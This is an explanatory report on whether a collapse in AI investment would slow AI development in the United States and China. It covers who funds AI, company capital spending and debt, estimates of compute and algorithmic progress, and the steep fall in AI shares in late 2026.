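# Whether a Collapse in AI Investment Would Slow AI Development in China and Other States, and What That Means for US Policy

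## Who pays for AI development in the United States and China

Private money pays for most artificial intelligence (AI) development in the United States. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and need very large amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run them. Much of that compute sits in data centres owned by the large cloud companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which buy more AI chips than anyone else in the country. Companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and the specialist developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI also do much of the spending in China, but the Chinese government steers and subsidises the industry far more than the US government does.

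If investors withdrew, American AI development would probably slow. It is harder to say whether China would slow too, but American officials would need to answer that before deciding whether to rescue AI firms, keep chips from China or slow the technology on purpose. China might continue because the state pays, or it might slow because its companies depend on the same capital markets, chips and research. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank analysis, offers support for both views. It describes a state-led system of finance in China, but also cites an official American count of 286 Chinese companies listed on US stock exchanges, including Alibaba and Baidu.

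Money for AI development comes from several sources, though both answers treat it as a single thing. A shock to one source may not affect the others.

### From share prices to research

A fall in share prices can slow AI research by reducing companies' access to finance, and with it the compute they can buy. Investors pay share prices to one another, so a company loses no cash when its price drops. The drop affects the company when it needs to raise money. To raise $10 billion after a 40% fall, it must sell two-thirds more shares than before, and lenders and venture investors may also become more cautious. Access to finance determines how much a company can spend beyond its own earnings. The compute it buys (chips, data centres, rented cloud capacity) limits how large a model its researchers can train and how many experiments they can run. Research progress is usually affected after a delay,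 because data centres take time to build and models take time to train.

A fall in a company's share price need not stop it from raising money or investing. Alibaba's shares had fallen about 40% in 2026 by the time of its November results, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. But the company launched a $10 billion sale of new shares in August, and its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) rose 60% from a year earlier in the September quarter.

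Contracts also keep spending going. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus another $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Together, these are roughly five times the company's planned capital expenditure for 2026. Alphabet could try to renegotiate some of these commitments, but it could not simply stop buying. Even if purchases stopped, researchers would still have the chips already installed, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

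Problems in the middle of the chain can also reduce spending. In October, Microsoft lowered its expected capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, the investor Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Follow the CAPEX*. A fall in purchases is therefore weak evidence of a shortage of money unless the reason for the fall is known.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, divide the AI industry into layers, including chips, cloud services, model developers and start-ups. They argue that prices in one layer can exceed what likely earnings justify while real revenue supports prices in another. Chip makers may earn a great deal in the same year that application firms with thin profits fail. But the layers buy from each other. OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle in 2025, and if OpenAI could no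 longer raise money, Oracle would lose a customer for data centres it had already begun building. Wang and Chen say that debt and "circular" deals, in which companies finance their own customers, can also spread trouble from one layer to another.

### Three sizes of downturn

It helps to name downturns by how far along the chain they get.

A repricing is a fall in share prices. Investors lose wealth and companies raise less from new shares, but companies can still get financing and keep buying. AI shares in the United States and China have gone through a steep repricing in 2026.

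A finance freeze is worse because companies cannot sell new shares or bonds, or close a venture round, on acceptable terms. It does the most harm to developers that spend more than they earn and have no other business to fund them. A company with large profits from other businesses can wait for financing to return.

A spending cut is a fall in capital expenditure, in which companies cancel chip orders and leave data centres unbuilt. The October forecasts showed no such cut. By Fitzgerald's tally, the large cloud companies' combined spending plans for 2026 had grown from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October, only slightly below the July range.

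"AI investment collapse" here means a large and lasting fall in the money available for AI development. A finance freeze qualifies if it lasts, as does a deep spending cut that companies make because they lack money, but a repricing alone does not.

### Where the money comes from

Profits from older businesses, such as advertising, online retail and office software, still cover most of the American build-out. The large cloud companies spent $207 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was negative by about $45 billion at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta combined, and positive by $18.6 billion at Microsoft. Together, the companies therefore covered roughly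 87% of their capital expenditure from operations, or about 72% if Microsoft is excluded. The rest had to come from reserves, borrowing or the sale of securities.

The same calculation suggests that China's giants covered less of their capital expenditure from operations. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan on capital expenditure in the quarter, more than in the whole of 2025, and had negative free cash flow of 69 billion. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion and had negative free cash flow of 34.5 billion. These figures imply that operations paid for about a third of Alibaba's capital expenditure and perhaps 15% of Tencent's. One quarter is limited evidence, companies define free cash flow differently, and large prepayments for compute distorted Tencent's result. Still, the state does not appear to be simply paying for either company's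 AI spending.

Alibaba's online shopping and cloud businesses in effect pay for Qwen, a leading Chinese model. The division that builds and sells the Qwen models took in 4.4 billion yuan in the quarter and lost 10.5 billion, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The group as a whole still made an operating profit. Specialist developers have no parent company to cover their losses, and shares in two of them, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, have fallen to around a tenth of their peak.

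The gap between the two countries is widest in venture capital and other private investment. American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of it in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford University's annual survey of the field. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was more than three times the Chinese total. American investment is also more recent, with about 38% of the total recorded since 2013 arriving in 2025, compared with 9% in China. A 60% fall would return American private investment to its 2024 level.

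Stanford HAI counts funding rounds in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. This leaves out established companies' capital expenditure, which is larger than the funding rounds in both countries. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts AI capital expenditure in 2025 at $490 billion for American firms and $98 billion for Chinese ones. Adding these totals to the funding rounds would count some dollars twice, because developers spend much of what they raise renting compute from the cloud companies, and the rent helps pay for the data centres.

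Debt has grown quickly as spending has overtaken cash flow. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. JPMorgan's analysts expect the world's biggest AI companies to borrow $450 billion in that market in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. The companies must repay bondholders whether or not AI earns what they hope, so each year of heavy borrowing makes a freeze in financing more dangerous.

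Companies are also raising money by selling securities. Alphabet has planned an $85 billion sale, and Meta has planned a $95 billion sale backed by Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Because those three companies make chips, Meta's deal resembles the circular financing that worries Wang and Chen. Chinese companies can sell shares to foreigners in Hong Kong or New York, which is the best reason to think a Wall Street panic would affect them. But Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors, and JPMorganChase notes that Beijing is reportedly preparing its own limits on foreign money in Chinese AI.

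Public funding for AI is small in the United States. Stanford HAI estimates that federal AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, an amount the large cloud companies now spend in nine days. China's government guidance funds, which invest public money in chosen industries, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, though annual investment may have risen recently, and the figure excludes other state help such as cheap electricity. JPMorganChase's $98 billion figure for Chinese firms does not separate state-owned companies from private ones. The state's share of Chinese AI spending is therefore uncertain, but guidance funds alone cannot account for most of it.

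The table compares the main figures, with yuan amounts converted at about 6.7 to the dollar, the rate implied by Alibaba's results in 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

| Measure | United States | China | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 to 1 |
| Of which generative AI (Stanford HAI) | $163.6bn | $1.5bn | 110 to 1 |
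| AI capital expenditure, 2025 (JPMorganChase) | $490bn | $98bn | 5 to 1 |
| Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 (Finance.ua; City News Service) | $207bn (large cloud companies) | $19.7bn (Alibaba and Tencent) | 10 to 1 |

The United States outspends China by a factor of five on some measures and more than a hundred on others. Estimates differ even for capital expenditure alone. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that American firms spent ten times as much as Chinese firms on data centres in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. That is double JPMorganChase's ratio for 2025, perhaps because Rhodium Group counts only data centres, or because JPMorganChase took its American and Chinese totals from separate research notes. Private investment figures matter most for judging the effects of a finance freeze, and they suggest that American developers have far more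 to lose. Capital expenditure is the better guide to the effects on research, since it pays for the compute.

### What each country is buying

American money goes mainly into frontier models and the data centres behind them. Investors are betting that the most capable systems will soon bring the largest returns. Chinese spending leans towards putting AI to use in factories, hospitals, offices and public services. The government's "AI+" programme aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027, a target that Rhodium Group considers vague and hard to measure.

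Cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, suit that aim. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (late 2025) put the price of a million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) at $2.50 for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and $15 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Rhodium Group, Chinese models made up 41% of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and American models 31%. But downloads bring in little money, and some Chinese developers have already tightened their licences to get large commercial users to pay.

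The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Chinese companies are still pursuing frontier AI. Zhipu AI's founder told staff in July that the company was still working towards artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba said in September that it was training its next generation of Qwen. It is also unclear whether China leads in adoption. CSIS cites a Microsoft estimate that 15.4% of working-age people in China use AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States, but China ranked ahead in an earlier survey of organisations.

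The difference in emphasis still affects what "slowing" would mean, because a country can keep installing existing models in its factories after it stops paying for larger ones. A collapse in AI investment might therefore slow Chinese frontier research much more than Chinese adoption. An American official worried about cyberweapons would assess that result differently from one worried about manufacturing.

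Export controls, as well as money, limit what Chinese companies can buy. These controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making equipment or related services to other countries, and the United States uses them to restrict China's access to compute. In November Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term data centre targets and its overall investment plan. He still expected Alibaba's spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

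## How far a fall in spending would slow AI research

AI researchers use chips that companies have bought over several years, so a fall in spending would slow the growth of their computing power long before it removed most of what they already have. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, retires 10 units a year and buys 100 a year during the boom. After another year at that pace, it would have 190 units. If it halved its purchases, it would have 140, and if it bought nothing, it would have 90. After five years without purchases, it would still have 50 units, compared with 550 if it had kept buying at the boom's pace.

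The real boom has been steeper than this. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the total tripled during that year, so buyers must have added about 13 million. Chips also become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year. If buyers had simply repeated their 2025 spending, the stock would have grown by about 87% in 2026 and 60% in 2027. With half the spending it would still have grown by about 43% in 2026. (Retirements would lower these figures a little.)

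This cushion protects Google and Meta, which own most of the chips they use, better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to keep paying rent on theirs. But a developer that still had money could expand even if the world's total stock of chips did not, because there would be plenty of chips to rent from others. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half.

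### Flat compute and the pace of progress

Suppose the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, and better methods, known as algorithmic progress, add a factor of three. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows 15-fold a year. If compute stops growing, only the threefold gain from better methods remains. Because the two factors multiply, we compare the growth rates using logarithms: ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71, so effective compute would grow at about 41% of its earlier rate. A tenfold gain would take 25 months instead of ten.

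Newer estimates change the answer only slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives fivefold annual growth in training compute for the largest models, but its range for algorithmic progress is twofold to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* has more recent figures for compute, from November 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, which means roughly 5.2 and 3.9 times as much compute each year after allowing for better chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, while the central estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) range from four to eight times.

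| Estimates used | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Former pace left if compute is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5× | 3× | 41% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low | 5× | 2× | 30% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high | 5× | 6× | 53% |
| Epoch AI (Anthropic); Whitfill and colleagues | 5.2× | 3.5× | 43% |
| Epoch AI (OpenAI); Whitfill and colleagues | 3.9× | 3.5× | 48% |
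| Epoch AI (OpenAI); *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, high | 3.9× | 8× | 60% |

The algorithmic figure is the least reliable. Whitfill and colleagues give a 95% interval of about twofold to 37-fold a year for their estimate. Combined with Anthropic's compute growth, that range would leave between 29% and 69% of the former pace.

Flat compute is also a harsher assumption than flat spending, because chips keep improving. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives separate yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms. Removing the investment factor (flat spending) leaves 62% of the former pace, and removing the hardware factor as well (flat compute) leaves 45%. In the example of the company with 100 units, keeping compute flat means cutting purchases by 90%, from 100 units a year to 10. A collapse could be that deep, but a milder one would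 leave compute growing. If the world's 2025 spending were halved and algorithms still improved by a factor of 3.5 a year, a little over two-thirds of the former pace would remain in the first year.

### Whether better methods need more compute

All these calculations assume that algorithmic progress would continue regardless of what happened to compute. There are two good reasons to doubt this assumption.

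One reason a fall in spending could slow AI research is that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use a lot of compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs took up a minority of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. If research compute stopped growing, researchers could not keep increasing the number of ideas they test or the scale of the tests.

The other is that some methods pay off only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that others in the literature account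 for less than another tenfold gain.

They found most of the missing gain in the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind today's language models. A Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that, on a logarithmic scale, this change and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute. Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from running a few good ideas on more and more chips.

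That would make flat compute much more damaging. If half of the algorithmic gain depends on growing compute, the 41% in the first calculation becomes 20%. If all of it does, progress eventually stops. But Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and had to extrapolate a long way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, but only because there was too little data to test this.

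*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 released models by their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or three to four a year, in line with the other estimates. Over the same period, the compute used for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shared methods supplied only about 19% of the combined gain, so if compute stayed flat, progress would continue at about a fifth of its former pace rather than two-fifths.

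This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. The comparison therefore overstates how fast frontier compute grew. The result for smaller models is more useful here. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. A shortage of compute would therefore set back a developer trying to match last year's best model less than one trying to build next year's, and most Chinese developers are closer to the first case.

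### Forecasts of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues built the dependence on experiments into a forecast. They measure progress by time horizon, a yardstick from the AI evaluation organisation METR: the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to

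dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. Over time, algorithms come to improve at λ/β times the rate at which experimental compute grows. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive that one is proportional to the other. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

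In this model, the pace of progress eventually falls to zero if compute stays flat. The slowdown would be gradual because researchers with a fixed amount of compute still find improvements, but more and more slowly. In a variant that includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts progress by 45% instead of 50%. The relationship is linear, so with flat compute, progress would continue at about a tenth of its former pace as long as staff numbers kept growing. The 41% figure is therefore a better estimate for the first year or so of a freeze than for the fifth.

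They then applied the model to a 2025 projection of OpenAI's compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI system that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the work towards them falls in the slow period. These delays result from slower growth in spending, not from a collapse.

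The evidence for the model is decent but thin. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in compute. A single straight line on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon, and 95% after they adjusted for inefficient training. However, they inferred many of those horizons from other benchmarks, and the largest models gained less than the line predicts. If returns to compute do diminish, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. They also assume that AI systems will not speed up research enough to make up for missing chips.

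Compute growth may slow even if investors keep funding it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. It is not yet clear that this slowdown has begun. The paper forecast that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2 times a year, but OpenAI's spending on compute is now tripling each year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to the world's AI compute have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, with no statistically significant sign of further slowing.

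In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a somewhat earlier date, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than in 2026, when a batch of new compute was still due to arrive. He worries that scaling gives poor returns. He told the organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that increase takes about five years. If it grows only through algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, it takes nearly 13. But past reductions in error that looked small have come with large gains in what models can do, so it is hard to know how much the next halving would improve them.

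*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* argues, more optimistically, that if investment merely stabilises as a share of the economy, annual gains of threefold in algorithms and 1.4-fold in hardware would still multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. The arithmetic is right, but it relies on the independence that Gundlach and colleagues question. *Slowdown After 2028* is much more pessimistic, projecting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that the equivalent of the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

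### What could soften or deepen the slowdown

A collapse would make compute cheaper for anyone still buying. The price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight, and it would presumably fall if many customers stopped renting at once.

The chips of a failed company would also remain usable. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy computing systems for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic defaults, the chip supplier Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Google has similar rights at one of the data centres involved. Lenders designed these terms to recover money, but they would also pass working compute to a stronger firm. Total compute would not rise, and nobody has tested such contracts in a general panic. Broadcom could also owe up to $29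 billion on this deal while its own sales were falling.

Developers could do more training with the chips they have. Epoch AI thinks they could keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two by taking chips away from other work, though they would run fewer experiments. They could also train for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, but expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months and extending them further is no longer worthwhile.

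Serving paying customers, however, would take chips away from research. In December 2025 Anthropic was expecting to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, so it depended heavily on investors. You and Bye (2026) note in *An update on AI's most important number* that its annual revenue rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. That is about $16 billion a quarter, compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger, and it has other costs, but its customers could now pay for much of the compute it already uses. You and Bye expect revenue from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to keep growing for a while even if the models stop improving.

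A company that relied on those customers would have to serve them first. If it split its compute evenly between research and customers, and customers needed 50% more while the total stayed flat, research compute would fall by half. Greater efficiency would relieve some of this pressure. According to Epoch AI's figures, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold. Even so, research could shrink at a company with full data centres and rising sales.

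Staff cuts might slow AI research more than a shortage of chips would. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which researchers have about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and experimental compute has one-third. With those weights, halving the compute for experiments lowers the combined research input by about 20%, and halving the staff lowers it by 37%. The estimate comes from one company and assumes that people and chips can substitute for each other fairly smoothly, which may not hold when either becomes very scarce. Dismissed researchers can join another company and take their knowledge with them.

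AI systems that do research are the biggest unknown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether they could keep progress accelerating with no growth in chips or human researchers. In his model, AI systems must become able to do a larger share of research tasks and must also do more work per unit of compute. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has to produce more than one doubling on both measures, or progress slows. His central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the share of tasks and 1.07, barely enough, for efficiency. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

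If he is right, a collapse that came late enough might not slow research. But he counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and training. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats a shortage of that compute as the best objection to the idea of such an explosion, though its author thinks one is possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that historical estimates of algorithmic progress do not meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration unless further feedback loops help. Heavily automated research would probably make a developer depend less on hiring and more on compute.

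The long-run effect of a collapse depends on what happens when investment returns. *Cruxes for overhang* describes two possibilities for a developer that pauses scaling. It may resume at its old rate and never recover the lost time, or it may catch up to where it would have been. The outcome is likely to fall between the two, because better methods found during the pause would help the developer catch up, but the time needed for construction would slow it down. Epoch AI estimates that companies need about half a year to buy large numbers of chips, one to two years to build a data centre and four to five years to build a new chip factory. A freeze that stopped work on factories could therefore still limit compute several years after investors returned.

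## The 2026 fall in AI shares and what followed in AI companies

AI shares fell steeply in both China and the United States in the second half of 2026, starting in China. The STAR 50, an index of 50 technology companies listed in Shanghai, lost more than 40%, or about $480 billion of market value, in the four months to 29 October, according to CNA's *Has China’s AI bubble burst?*. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, peaked on 6 October, too late for its fall to have started the Chinese one, although American chip shares had also peaked in June.

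### Chinese shares and the state's purchases

Chinese AI shares had further to fall because investors had paid more for them relative to earnings. At its peak, the STAR 50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' earnings over the previous year. In late October it still traded at about 100 times earnings, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, according to *In China, the AI Bubble Has Already Burst*, a Reuters report published by Republic World. The robot maker Unitree had lost half its value since listing in August, and the chip makers MetaX and Moore Threads had each lost half of theirs since July.

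These losses could make it harder for AI companies to raise money later. The Chinese government has encouraged savers to buy shares, partly to fund the AI boom. Many savers have now moved their money into safer assets, and Reuters expects technology companies to sell fewer new shares as a result.

The government tried to stop the fall by buying shares. On 3 November, 76.7 billion yuan flowed into nine funds favoured by the national team, the state-backed investors that buy shares to steady the market, according to Bloomberg data in Mint (2026). The Business Times' *China’s record state fund rescue masks deepening investor gloom* reports a record inflow of 90 billion yuan ($13.5 billion) on 20 November. A week later, the cabinet called for more state buying. Other investors can use the same funds, so the inflows are only a rough measure of what the state spent.

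This money goes to investors who are selling shares, and none of it goes directly to AI developers. The inflow on 20 November alone was larger than Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter. A company benefits only if its share price recovers and it then sells new shares. Prices had not recovered by 23 November, when the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies fell again. Shares in smaller companies, which get less support from the national team, had fallen 14% in the previous week.

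Another part of the rescue could even take money away from investment. China's central bank made it cheaper for banks to lend to companies that buy back their own shares, and the chairman of the memory-chip maker CXMT proposed a buyback of 2.5 billion to 5 billion yuan, which CXMT could not then spend on factories. Banks said they wanted more than 200 billion yuan from the programme, but by late November companies had made little use of it.

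### From record highs to a near bear market in the United States

American investors became more worried about AI spending when the four large cloud companies published their results at the end of October. They lost about $900 billion of market value in a day, $500 billion of it at Alphabet, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet's cloud revenue had doubled in a year, but investors objected to the cost of meeting demand, which had pushed free cash flow below zero at three of the four companies.

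Losses grew after the midterm elections on 3 November. Two days later, Reuters reported that Nasdaq-100 companies were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value in one session (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, The Korea Times, 2026). On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28% and lost the last of its gains for the year, AFP reported (The Standard, 2026). By 25 November an index of chip makers' shares had fallen 43% from its June record, CNA (2026) reported, and Alphabet's shares were about 35% below their mid-year level.

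As of 1 December, neither the Nasdaq nor the S&P 500 had entered a confirmed bear market, which requires a close 20% below the record, according to the column *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026). Prices were still falling on 4 December, when the Nasdaq was down nearly 2% and Nvidia more than 7% by early afternoon in New York, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

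### Who can still raise money

The best-known developers raised large sums while share prices were falling. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it listed on 19 November, a day before the Nasdaq fell 5.28%. The following week, its shares traded as low as 11% below their offer price. The buyers bear that loss and Anthropic keeps the cash, but it would have to sell about 12% more shares to raise the same amount at the lower price.

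The new money would cover more than two years of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at the third-quarter rate, or about 11 months if that spending kept growing fourfold a year. Customer revenue would make the money last longer. But Anthropic has said it may also need to borrow, so a freeze in financing in 2027 could still affect the company.

DeepSeek did at least as well for its size. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported on 22 October that the company had twice increased its fundraising target. By late November it had completed a round of roughly 100 billion yuan, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). That figure came from unnamed sources, but company filings show that the founder's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%, which is consistent with new investors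 buying in. The round is larger than all private investment in Chinese AI companies in 2025, which Stanford HAI put at $12.4 billion.

Investors valued DeepSeek at about $86 billion, up from just over $50 billion in June, even though the STAR 50 had lost two-fifths of its value in between. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), the round would fund model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment, and the largest prospective investors include Tencent and the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek is also reportedly building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. At least some private Chinese investors were therefore still willing to fund frontier AI after the fall in shares.

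Banks have also kept lending to large Chinese technology companies. In September, more than two months after Chinese AI shares began to fall, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, signed an agreement to borrow $29.6 billion from 28 banks. Chinese banks promised 64% of the money, according to Now Finance's *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*, and HSBC was among the largest foreign lenders.

Huawei, which makes AI chips as well as phones and network equipment, took a seven-year loan of 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) from six Chinese banks. It had first approached several multinational banks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Lianhe Zaobao's *华为据报获中资银行150亿人民币境外贷款*. The loan is for general purposes and equals only about an eighth of what Huawei spent on research and development in the first half of the year. It suggests that Chinese banks will lend to a company under American sanctions, but it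 is weaker evidence that they could pay for a national AI programme.

Smaller and more indebted companies are having a harder time. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a company that borrows heavily to build data centres and rents out the compute. By 25 November, the yield on its bonds due in 2031 had risen to almost 18%. Someone who bought the bonds at that yield would earn almost 18% a year if CoreWeave repaid the debt in full, so new lenders would probably want a similar return. At that rate, borrowing $10 billion would cost about $1.8 billion a year in interest. CoreWeave is close to a finance freeze and may already be in one.

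The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, SpaceX and Alphabet against default has also reached record highs. But Alphabet can pay for most of its spending from its operations, and it could cut that spending if borrowing became too expensive. CoreWeave is much less able to wait out high borrowing costs.

Trouble at neoclouds can affect the frontier developers that rent compute from them. Nscale, a British neocloud, has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic that depends on a site in West Virginia. Construction delays and residents' protests have held up the site. Nscale lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $141 million, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by The Insider (2026). Microsoft has turned down an option to more than double the capacity it rents from Nscale in Texas, which could complicate Nscale's plan to list its shares. If Nscale could not finish its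 sites, Anthropic would have to find compute elsewhere, even if it had plenty of cash.

In China, the companies most at risk are those that spend heavily and earn little. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told CNA that they would face lower valuations and delays, while the state would probably protect firms it considers important. The Hong Kong investor Hong Hao expects many companies to drop their plans to list. So far, the larger companies are going ahead with theirs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, confidentially filed for a Hong Kong listing in November, The Straits Times reported, and DeepSeek may list in 2027.

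### Spending plans and cancelled data centres

Companies in both countries were still increasing their spending in the latest figures. The large cloud companies plan $232 billion of capital expenditure in the fourth quarter, up from $207 billion in the third. Fitzgerald notes that Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026 and that Alphabet also expects a significant increase. He thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

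Bank of America estimates that the companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they bring in, according to LaC News24. Cash from operations would then cover about 86% of their spending, almost the same share as in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's plan is riskier. Finance.ua reports that it intends to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee in 2027, after investing a total of $88 billion in 2026.

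The American companies announced these plans before the worst of the November falls, so they could still change them. Chinese companies reported later. On 18 November, after more than four months of falling Chinese shares, Tencent said its capital expenditure would stay near its peak through 2027 and then probably decline, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

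Tencent can probably afford this plan, although it now has more debt than cash. Without advance payments for compute, its third-quarter free cash flow would have been a positive 16.9 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Tencent expects these payments to shrink now that it has signed long-term contracts.

Alibaba's shares reached a 22-month low the day before it published its results, yet its finance chief, Toby Xu, promised to keep investing in AI. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* (2026) reports that he also said the company was aiming for positive free cash flow. That goal may limit how much more it can spend. According to 东方财富网, Alibaba attributes part of the 60% rise in its capital expenditure to higher component prices and the timing of purchases, so its compute has probably grown by less than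 60%.

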